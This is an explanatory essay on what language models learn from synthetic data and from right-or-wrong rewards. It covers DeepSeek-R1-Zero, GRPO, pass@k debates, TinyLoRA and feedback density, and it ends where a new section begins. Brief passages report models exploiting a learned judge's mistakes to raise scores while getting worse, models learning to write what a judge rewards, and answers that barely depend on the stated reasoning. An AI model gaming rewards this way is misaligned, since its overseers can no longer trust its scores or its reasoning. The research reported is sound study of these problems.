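The last term is the information the signal provides about X beyond what the data already contain. Training is information-open if this term is greater than zero. If a model trains only on its predecessor's output, there is no signal, and the model can contain at most as much information about X as its predecessor did. Sampling errors usually leave it with less, as in the Wikipedia experiment.

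Li and colleagues saw this in a model they had trained to judge other models' answers. The judge had to infer what each user wanted, and each version trained on the judgments of the one before. The answers it judged stayed the same, but it became stricter in every round until it rejected nearly all of them. A fixed standard could have prevented this drift. Li and colleagues count fixed teacher models and fixed judges as outside signals, along with test suites and proof checkers.

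The rule also explains why Llama 2 appeared to improve by choosing among its own summaries, since the new articles were an outside signal. EntiGraph fits the rule too if Llama 3 is the starting point, because Llama 3 lacked much of the information in the documents, and GPT-4 used those documents to write the training text.

The answer changes if the documents count as part of the initial data D. Setting aside anything GPT-4 added from its own knowledge, the new texts then contain no further information about X, so I(X;S|D) is zero. By the criterion, they should give no benefit over the documents, yet the smaller model learned more from them than it had from the documents. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the smaller model was still far below the limit after training on the documents, and training on the restatements brought it closer.

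Proof checkers raise the same difficulty. If D contains the axioms and the rules of logic, their verdicts add no information by Shannon's measure. Li and colleagues still count proof checkers among the best outside signals, and in practice they are right, because no model can work out all the verdicts for itself. To justify counting them, the criterion would need a measure of information for learners with limited computing power, such as the one Finzi and colleagues proposed.

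A model could even improve at a task with no outside signal. In Glimmerhold's world, a model answered more questions correctly when it first wrote down the intermediate step. Suppose it answered each question several times this way and trained on the most common answer. If its mistakes varied, it could get better at answering directly without learning any new fact. The gains would end once it could directly answer every question it could already work out, and they could reverse if it repeated the same mistakes. The criterion therefore holds as a limit on information but is too strict as a rule about performance. Li and colleagues call their framework primarily qualitative and say the criterion mostly formalizes an intuition.

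### Form and content

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, the language researcher Anna Rogers (2026) objects that synthetic text can improve a model's grasp of form but not of content. She argues that developers can generate more summaries to teach a model what a summary looks like, but people must keep supplying the facts in them and the patterns of the language.

Rogers's title refers to the "bitter lesson", an argument by the computer scientist Rich Sutton that general methods using a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on researchers' knowledge. His examples included chess and Go. In the longer version of her argument, on ICLR Blogposts, Rogers replies that a computer can generate any number of games, each with equally reliable information, but people have to write text. Synthetic text still depends on people, because the model that writes it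 learned from the same human knowledge.

The news summaries support Rogers's argument almost exactly. Llama 2 became better at summarizing without more human summaries to learn from, but journalists had written the articles and supplied every fact. The experiments on model collapse also support her argument. She emphasizes that a language contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones, which no corpus covers completely. Repeated training on synthetic data loses the rare patterns first, so the model's output becomes least reliable where human text already had few examples.

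The distinction is less clear when a text's content has consequences that nobody has written down. The eigenvalues of a new random matrix are content, and a transformer learned to calculate them from another transformer's answers with the help of a verifier. Rogers could accept this example, since her claim exempts abstract logic and physics and covers only subjects where human knowledge is a large part of what is modeled. But a model can also derive a fact about a society, such as the name of the governor of the place where Glimmerhold died, from two experts' separate statements. EntiGraph's texts also make the distinction less clear, because changing the form of the documents let a model learn more of their content.

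Her argument is strongest for facts that don't follow from anything in the corpus. If Morrathis Voidstrider lost the governorship last week, the old documents still name him as governor, and training a model on a thousand new texts based on them would only raise the probability it gives to the wrong answer.

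## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: learning from checked answers

Rogers's objection applies less to mathematics, where a program can check a final answer without examining the steps that led to it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that learned to solve mathematics and programming problems from such checks, with no human solutions to imitate at this stage of training. *Nature* published a revised account of the work that September.

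### Attempts, answers and rewards

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Developers often train a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. Written solutions also tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them.

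The problems DeepSeek used for this kind of training included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek gave the model the same instruction with every problem, which was to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. For a mathematics question, a program compared the answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for using the markers correctly, but its reward did not depend on the quality of its reasoning. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

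DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to judge answers to these problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This happened when the company used such a judge to make a later model more helpful. The scores the judge gave kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the results. An attempt with the reward r receives the advantage

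A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and leave aside the reward for the markers. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one of the eight attempts is right, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

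If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless detour in a correct attempt becomes more likely along with the useful steps. Over many attempts, detours should appear about as often in wrong answers as in correct ones, so their effects should mostly cancel out, while useful steps appear more often in correct answers.

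An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict how well a partial attempt will turn out, much like AlphaZero's value estimate. That prediction is difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later reject what it has written so far. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it needs no second network. It also limits how much each update can gain from changing a probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

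R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or about 5.3 million attempts. The run took a little over eight days on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, excluding the training of the base model. Given the limits on the length of each attempt, the run generated at most about 210 billion tokens, so the estimate that DeepSeek-R1 generated trillions of tokens in its reasoning training looks too high.

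### What R1-Zero learned

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model solved the 30 problems from 2024 in 15.6 per cent of its attempts at the start of training and 77.9 per cent at the end. (The January version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0 per cent.) Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

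The model could have seen some of these problems in its corpus. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases. R1-Zero's score of 88.1 per cent on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad is better evidence, because the contest took place after the corpus ended in July of that year.

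R1-Zero's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared in early training and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both the accuracy and the length of the reasoning jumped.

Nobody had rewarded the model for rechecking its work, but it probably didn't invent the habit. The base model's corpus contained a lot of mathematics and code, including written reasoning, and some of its web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models. According to Guo and colleagues, this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. The results also depended on the base model. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, the same approach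 failed to produce meaningful gains on AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. It worked with models of 32 billion weights or more.

In the reinforcement learning itself, the problems, their answers or tests, and the checking rule came from outside the model, while the methods came from its own attempts. The answer to a mathematics problem is derived information that somebody worked out in advance. The answer to a science question may be observed information from an experiment. In either case, the verdict on an attempt carries at most one bit and doesn't show how to reach the answer.

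### Why tree search did not work

DeepSeek also tried to train a language model with Monte Carlo tree search, the search method used in AlphaZero. The model divided its answers into steps, and a value model guided the search through possible steps. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results.

A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every position. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. Training a value model to judge half-finished reasoning was also hard. Tree search with a value model trained beforehand could still improve answers, but DeepSeek could not achieve repeated improvement as AlphaZero had. Guo and colleagues do not rule out that others could make it work.

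### Passing the reasoning on to smaller models

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, a more usable model, DeepSeek collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people and language models rewrite them in a more natural style. It then trained the base model on these rewritten solutions, followed by more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, so its main advantage over R1-Zero was in writing and following instructions.

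An intermediate version of R1 also produced a data set for distillation. It attempted each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts, about 600,000. The company added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It then trained six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, to predict this text token by token.

DeepSeek's January paper compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The same base model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6 per cent after distillation. The larger model had already found solutions that the smaller one would rarely or never have found by itself, and the smaller one could learn from every token of them.

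### Did the training create the ability?

R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6 per cent is an average over 30 problems. The base model could have solved about five of them every time and never solved the others, in which case training gave R1-Zero abilities that the base model lacked. Or it could have solved every problem in 15.6 per cent of attempts, in which case training only had to make correct attempts more common.

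To distinguish these possibilities, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A model that looks incapable of solving a problem when given one attempt may therefore solve it quite reliably when given several hundred.

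Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 95 per cent of attempts and the second never. The average scores are then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 50% |
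| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested several model families on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, by contrast, let models solve problems that had been out of their reach.

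Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) later got more mixed results from ordinary reinforcement learning, which they included as a comparison in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained five models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 18.2 points for a Llama model on MATH500 to a gain of 24.4 points for a Qwen model on AIME 2025. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

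Rare solutions are hard to reinforce with GRPO, partly because few groups of attempts contain one. If the model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, a group of 16 has only about a 15 per cent chance of containing a right answer. R1-Zero's training went through each problem just 1.6 times on average, so the model would usually have learned nothing from such a problem. Training on easier problems also changes the same weights and may make an unusual but correct approach even rarer.

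Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for signs of this by tracking attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Training on worked solutions activated many additional heads, most of which stayed active, while GRPO activated relatively few and later dropped many of them. They take this as a sign that GRPO mostly reuses what the base model has. But the role of these heads is uncertain, because switching off the supposed reasoning heads in a distilled model with 7 billion weights raised its AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. A model could also acquire a new ability by using its existing heads in a new combination.

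### Rewards given at random

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing habits, it might work even when rewards contain no information. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's score on the same 500 competition problems rose by 29.1 percentage points when training rewarded right answers and by 21.4 points when it rewarded attempts at random. Llama models and Ai2's OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

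The Qwen model often wrote computer code while reasoning, and it was more accurate when it did, although it couldn't run the code. Training with random rewards made this habit more common, even though such rewards don't favor any habit on average. The researchers traced the effect to the algorithm's limit on each update. Suppose the limit is 1.2 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 2 per cent can rise only to 2.4 per cent before the update stops rewarding the increase. A token at 85 per cent never reaches its limit, because that would be over 100 per cent. Likely tokens therefore have more room to gain, and the model drifts toward what it already tends to do.

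Memorization may also be part of the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave the same Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each of these 500 questions. The model completed more than half of them word for word, but could not do this with problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

These results make it risky to draw general conclusions from Qwen models and old test problems, which many studies in this dispute rely on. The results are less of a problem for R1-Zero, because it also did well in a competition held after the cutoff date of its training corpus.

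### Longer training and combined skills

Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Like DeepSeek, they penalized drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically replaced that copy. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed every attempt.

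The starting model was one DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so it already had a great deal of practice in mathematics but probably much less with the puzzles. Some of its failures may have come from unfamiliar answer formats, which would make the gain less impressive. The experiment still shows that results from short training on mathematics alone don't establish a general limit.

Making existing skills more reliable can also produce what looks like a new skill. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a base model gets each step right one time in ten. It gets all five right once in 100,000 attempts, so it would almost never solve the problem in 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 80 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 33 per cent of the time.

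*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. The researchers invented functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the corpus could not have contained them. They taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to apply each function. They then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another, rewarding only the right final string.

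The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor imitating correct solutions to the combined problems produced this ability. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. This is good evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can produce an ability that the model lacked in practice. However, the researchers had supplied the individual functions, and the problems required combining them.

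Cai and colleagues tried to help models solve problems they previously couldn't. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those that the model solved rarely or never. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the weaker model trained on them before a round of reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Across the five base models, there were 538 cases in which a model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases that they had solved before, leaving 350 failures.

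The stronger model's solutions were new information for the weaker one, so the result does not show that rewards alone can extend a model's abilities. The study also has no comparison with models trained only on those solutions, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unclear.

Some of its scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek reported that one of the models, which it had distilled from R1, solved 86 per cent of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the same model solved none in one attempt and 16.7 per cent in 256. Guessing numbers from 0 to 999 at random would solve 22.6 per cent in 256 attempts. The most likely explanation is that the test cut off the model's long reasoning before it gave an answer, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish in time.

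### A possible answer and a usable one

The random program's score also shows how lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. On four-option multiple-choice questions, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' rare successes on hard mathematics problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems, so luck can't explain their whole result.

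Wen and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a trained Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even when both had many attempts. If the checking model's judgments were reliable, some of the base model's apparent ability came from right answers with faulty reasoning.

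A trained model can also give right answers that depend little on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics task. They cut off its reasoning at different points and measured how likely it was to give the same answer immediately. If the cut barely changed that likelihood, the answer hardly depended on the missing text.

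During training, the answer's dependence on the model's reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and by the end it was close to zero on 18. On tasks where the reasoning mattered little, a model that learned to answer directly did about as well, so higher accuracy on those tasks is not evidence that a model has learned to reason. Yu and colleagues could correct the fall in dependence by first training the model on a few good worked solutions, or by also rewarding reasoning that affected the answer.

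Pass@k can't prove that an ability is absent either. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With unlimited attempts, even an untrained language model would eventually write out any given proof, because it gives every token some probability. Anyone who says that a base model "already" has an ability therefore has to state how much computation it may use, just as they would when asking what a bounded learner knows about the solution to a Sudoku.

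A rare right answer is useful only if someone can recognize it. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a base model 100 times and keep the program that passes. Someone with a new mathematics problem has no answer key, and if the right answer appears in 1 per cent of attempts and a particular wrong one in 20 per cent, a majority vote will choose the wrong one. R1-Zero's training used answer keys for old problems to make right answers more common on new problems, where the user may be unable to check them.

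## How much information a reward carries

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero received about 5.3 million verdicts on its attempts. Stored as one bit each, they would take up about 660 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. The change that improves a model at mathematics can be even smaller than that. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) kept all 7.6 billion weights of a Qwen model fixed and trained 13 extra numbers, which take up 26 bytes.

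### Training 13 numbers

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by matrices of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to train a model cheaply. It leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + AB.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If A is a single column and B is a single row, there are 8,192 numbers to train. Across all the matrices of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, even this smallest version of LoRA has about 3 million numbers to train.

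Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, goes much further. It uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the strongest patterns in each matrix, and then adds

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V contain the strongest patterns in W, and each P is a small random matrix that never changes. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Each number scales a fixed change to the weights, and many weight matrices can share the same number.

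The researchers trained the Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school math word problems. The model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes, 90,000 attempts in all, and earned a reward each time its answer matched the known one. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy worked solutions.

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
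|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The starting score of 76 per cent is doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper lists the same model at 88.2 per cent before training, a figure from another team, and a smaller Qwen model at 76.0. The newsletter post *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??* uses the higher figure and calls the experiments incomplete. If the higher figure is right, reinforcement learning on 13 numbers raised the score by about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised fine-tuning of so few numbers lowered it.

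Harder problems give better evidence. In reinforcement learning on 8,523 competition problems, training 13 parameters raised the model's average score on six tests from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent. Training 196 raised it to 53.2 per cent, and training all of them raised it to 55.2 per cent. The starting score and the 55.2 per cent figure again came from the other team. Llama models needed more parameters, about 500 to reach 85 per cent on GSM8K, and training fewer than five hardly helped.

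Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, enough to store the answers to a few dozen problems at most, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was in its weights and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. This fits the earlier finding that even random rewards improved a Qwen model's mathematics.

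All these tests were mathematical. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used TinyLoRA on a newer Qwen model for programming, general knowledge and database queries as well. They trained a larger adapter with rewards, then distilled it into a tiny one. The tiny adapters kept 84 to 97 per cent of the larger ones' accuracy and were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

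A small update also limits how much a model can have memorized. If the update fits into C bits and there were m training problems, the accuracy on new problems of the same kind is very unlikely to be lower than the training accuracy by much more than

√(C × ln 2 / 2m).

This is about 6 percentage points for a 5,000-bit update and 450,000 problems. Zhu and colleagues could use their full formula to guarantee an accuracy 9 to 51 points above the base model's, depending on the subject.

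### At most one bit per attempt

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p. The verdict "right" then carries −log₂ p bits, by the same formula as the penalty for a token in pretraining (the first training on the corpus), and "wrong" carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. The average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a success rate of 1 per cent, a right answer carries 6.6 bits, but only one attempt in 100 produces it. Each of the other 99 carries about 0.014 bits, because failure was likely. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt. This average peaks at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time.

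| Success rate | Average information per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 2% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 15% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 50% | 1 bit | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 15% |

The last column matters for GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem and learns nothing when they all receive the same reward.

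A million attempts therefore supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. At a success rate of 1 per cent, they supply about 10 kilobytes. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes 10 billion tokens to get this information, so it gets at most 0.0001 bits per token.

The attempts contain far more text than the verdicts, but the model wrote that text itself, so it brings in nothing from outside. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI researcher John Schulman and his colleagues at the company, makes this precise with the data processing inequality. In this kind of training, each update G is the product of two things. One is S, the direction that would make the attempt more likely, and the other is the advantage A, which depends on the reward. If R is the unknown rule that decides which attempts earn a reward, then, given everything that happened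 earlier in training,

I(G;R) ≤ H(A).

S depends only on the model and its random choices, so any information the update contains about R must come through A. A right-or-wrong reward limits that information to about one bit per attempt, however large the model is.

The limit applies to training like R1-Zero's but not to all reinforcement learning. Schulman and his colleagues point out that a system could also learn to predict what it observes during an attempt, such as the output of a program it runs, and this could supply many more bits.

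Thinking Machines used the limit of one bit per attempt to explain why small adapters work so well in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a Llama model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter has about 3 million weights, and earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per weight, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, which was more than enough. It learned as well as the full model. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded what they could store. Thinking Machines also predicted that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results.

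TinyLoRA's 13 numbers can hold only 208 of the 90,000 bits that the verdicts on GSM8K could have supplied, so most of those verdicts must have been redundant or unnecessary for the improvement.

### Comparison with pretraining

In pretraining, each token of human text shows the model what it should have predicted. Suppose an untrained model has to continue "The capital of France is". If it assigns equal probability to 100,000 tokens, reading "Paris" gives it 16.6 bits of information. If it had to guess and was told only whether each guess was right, it would need tens of thousands of guesses on average to find the right token.

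In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that pretraining supplies up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run, once the model can predict much of the text. He estimates that reinforcement learning on long reasoning supplies less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. He thinks an attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or more might need a million tokens. By his estimate, moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

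A model's initial success rate therefore matters a great deal. If raising the rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 took about as much computation as raising it from one in 100 to one in ten, a model that started at one in 100,000 would get almost no information from each reward for most of its training. An attempt gives more than half a bit only when the success rate is above about 11 per cent, and pretraining can reach that range with much less computation. This is one reason reinforcement learning tends to build on what a base model can already do, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't go further.

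Ord suspected that the low rate of information would mainly narrow what models learn. Pretraining on the whole internet teaches a model about thousands of subjects that its developers never considered. Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman skill at a particular task, but a program trained this way to play Go could not play tic-tac-toe. Ord expected that future models would surprise their developers with new abilities less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 had.

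Ord also acknowledged that his figures are upper limits, and that a bit about whether a method works may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. These limits do not show how fast a model improves, so in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* he used OpenAI's published test results. He estimated that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

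### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning has improved language models quickly, sometimes within a few hundred updates, even though rewards carry little information. This is probably because nearly all of that information concerns the task, while many of the bits in pretraining concern things that matter little for it, such as whether a writer chose "big" or "large".

Morris and colleagues give a similar explanation for why supervised fine-tuning fails with so few numbers. Two worked solutions may phrase the same step differently, such as "She has 12 left" and "That leaves 12". A model trained to copy them is penalized for every unexpected word, so it uses some of its limited capacity to learn the phrasing. When a model is trained with rewards, the updates for phrasing mostly cancel out over many attempts, as do those for pointless detours.

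The number of bits is also a poor measure of how much behavior changes. Suppose a base model can approach a problem in 1,024 ways, and one of them works much better. Ten bits are enough to identify it, and the model may then write every solution differently. The verdicts don't have to supply the method, which the model already has, or anything the model can work out by using it on new problems.

Reinforcement learning fails without a good base model. Ten bits of reward information can select one of 1,024 existing habits, but learning English requires many thousands of words and constructions. A model that outputs random tokens would also almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore often continue pretraining on text that resembles the task before they begin reinforcement learning.

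The limit of one bit per attempt applies to what a model can learn about the rule behind the rewards, which is the only information that comes from outside the model. It doesn't limit how much the model's behavior changes or how much the model can work out from what it already knows.

### What AlphaZero's search adds

Each AlphaZero game also ended with a single result, which carries about one bit when both sides win equally often. But the network learned from the search's move probabilities at every position too. In the earlier example with three moves, those probabilities corrected the network's guess by about two bits at a single position. A 200-move game has 200 such targets, although many would differ less from the network's guess.

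AlphaGo's search suggests a better move at every turn, so training doesn't have to work out later which moves helped. Dwarkesh describes this as the main difference from how language models learn. A language model that solves a problem in 100,000 tokens receives one reward, and it takes many attempts to determine which tokens helped. His description of the search's move as "strictly better" is too strong, because search can repeat the network's mistakes, as it did when KataGo misjudged a ring of stones.

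The extra bits were derived by computing with the network and the rules of the game, so they did not break the limit on how much a game's result can reveal. DeepSeek couldn't get this kind of search to repeatedly improve a language model, so developers have looked for other ways to give a model more feedback per attempt.

### Feedback on each step

One option is to reward each step rather than the whole path. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) defines both kinds of reward for a model that must find a path through a network of points. Suppose the path should lead from A to D, and the model writes A, B, C, D, but B and C aren't connected. A reward for the whole path is 0, the same as for a path with three mistakes. Rewards for each step are 0 for A to B, −1 for B to C, and +1 for reaching D, so they identify the step to change.

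Few tasks allow such exact checks. A proof in ordinary prose may contain a strange step that turns out to be useful, or a reasonable one that doesn't help. *RAPID* (2025), which trains small language models on mathematics and programming, rewards only finished answers because, citing DeepSeek's work, it expects that rewards for steps may not help when it is hard to predict whether a solution is on the right track. An unreliable judge of steps would supply more bits than a reward for the finished answer, but some of them would be wrong.

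Even perfectly accurate grades for each step can leave out why a step is wrong. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward gives the same zero to attempts with completely different errors, and proposes written comments on each step instead.

### Written advice

Written feedback is especially attractive for tasks without a definite answer. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Ye, Dong and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Coach*, 2026) calculate that 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry up to 17,600 bits, though they note that this is the channel's capacity and not a measure of useful information. The figure assumes that every token is equally likely. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the same text would carry about 3,000 bits, many of them about phrasing.

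In this method, a "coach" model reads an answer and a list of criteria, then writes general advice for similar tasks. For a chapter of a travel guide, it might advise using specific details instead of repeating "amazing". The teacher, a copy of the model being trained, receives this advice in its prompt. The model being trained answers without the advice, and training moves its probabilities at every token toward the teacher's, so it learns to write as if it had read the advice.

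Ye and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning from scores of 1 to 10, using 7,500 real user requests. In one experiment, they trained an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, using an unchanged copy of it to give the scores or advice. Before training, the model's answers beat a reference model's in 43.6 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test it did not train on. This rose to 45.9 per cent with scores and 50.8 per cent with advice. On a creative writing test, the two methods did equally well. When GPT-4o gave the scores or advice to a Qwen model, scores did slightly better on AlpacaEval.

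On the training requests, the scores improved the model's answers more than advice did, but on new requests they improved them less, which suggests that the model had partly learned to write what the judge scores highly. GPT-4o wrote the training criteria and also evaluated the answers in all these tests, so the results may partly reflect its biases. Ye and colleagues report the same trends with a stronger evaluator.

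When the coach was a copy of the original model, the only new outside information came from GPT-4o's criteria. The coach worked out what those criteria implied for each answer, and the teacher turned that into a target for every token. Much of the denser feedback came from computation, as with AlphaZero's search.

A trained teacher can also supply a target for every token. Zhu and colleagues found that their tiny adapters got about 10 per cent more reward on mathematics when they learned from the larger adapter than when they learned directly from rewards. This need not contradict the finding that so few numbers cannot absorb worked solutions, because the teacher here was the same base model after reinforcement learning, and it evaluated the student's own attempts. The teacher and student probably phrased things alike, so most of the differences between them would have reflected what the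 teacher had learned from rewards.

### Tasks of suitable difficulty

Developers can also get more information from right-or-wrong rewards by changing the tasks. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) examines the case where every attempt fails. In its task, a model searches for a path and earns a reward only if its answer matches the true path.

Suppose a model gets each step of such a path right half the time. It finds a ten-step path about once in 1,000 attempts, so the reward carries an average of 0.01 bits per attempt. It finds a two-step path in a quarter of attempts, so the reward carries 0.81 bits, and each attempt is also shorter. Practice on short paths can make the steps more reliable. If the model then gets 90 per cent of steps right, it finds the ten-step path in 35 per cent of attempts, and the reward carries 0.93 bits per attempt.

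By then the short paths have become too easy. The model finds a two-step path 81 per cent of the time, and further practice on short paths gives it less and less information as its success rate approaches 100 per cent. Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, but for other tasks developers have to keep supplying new problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

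## Absolute Zero: models that set their own tasks

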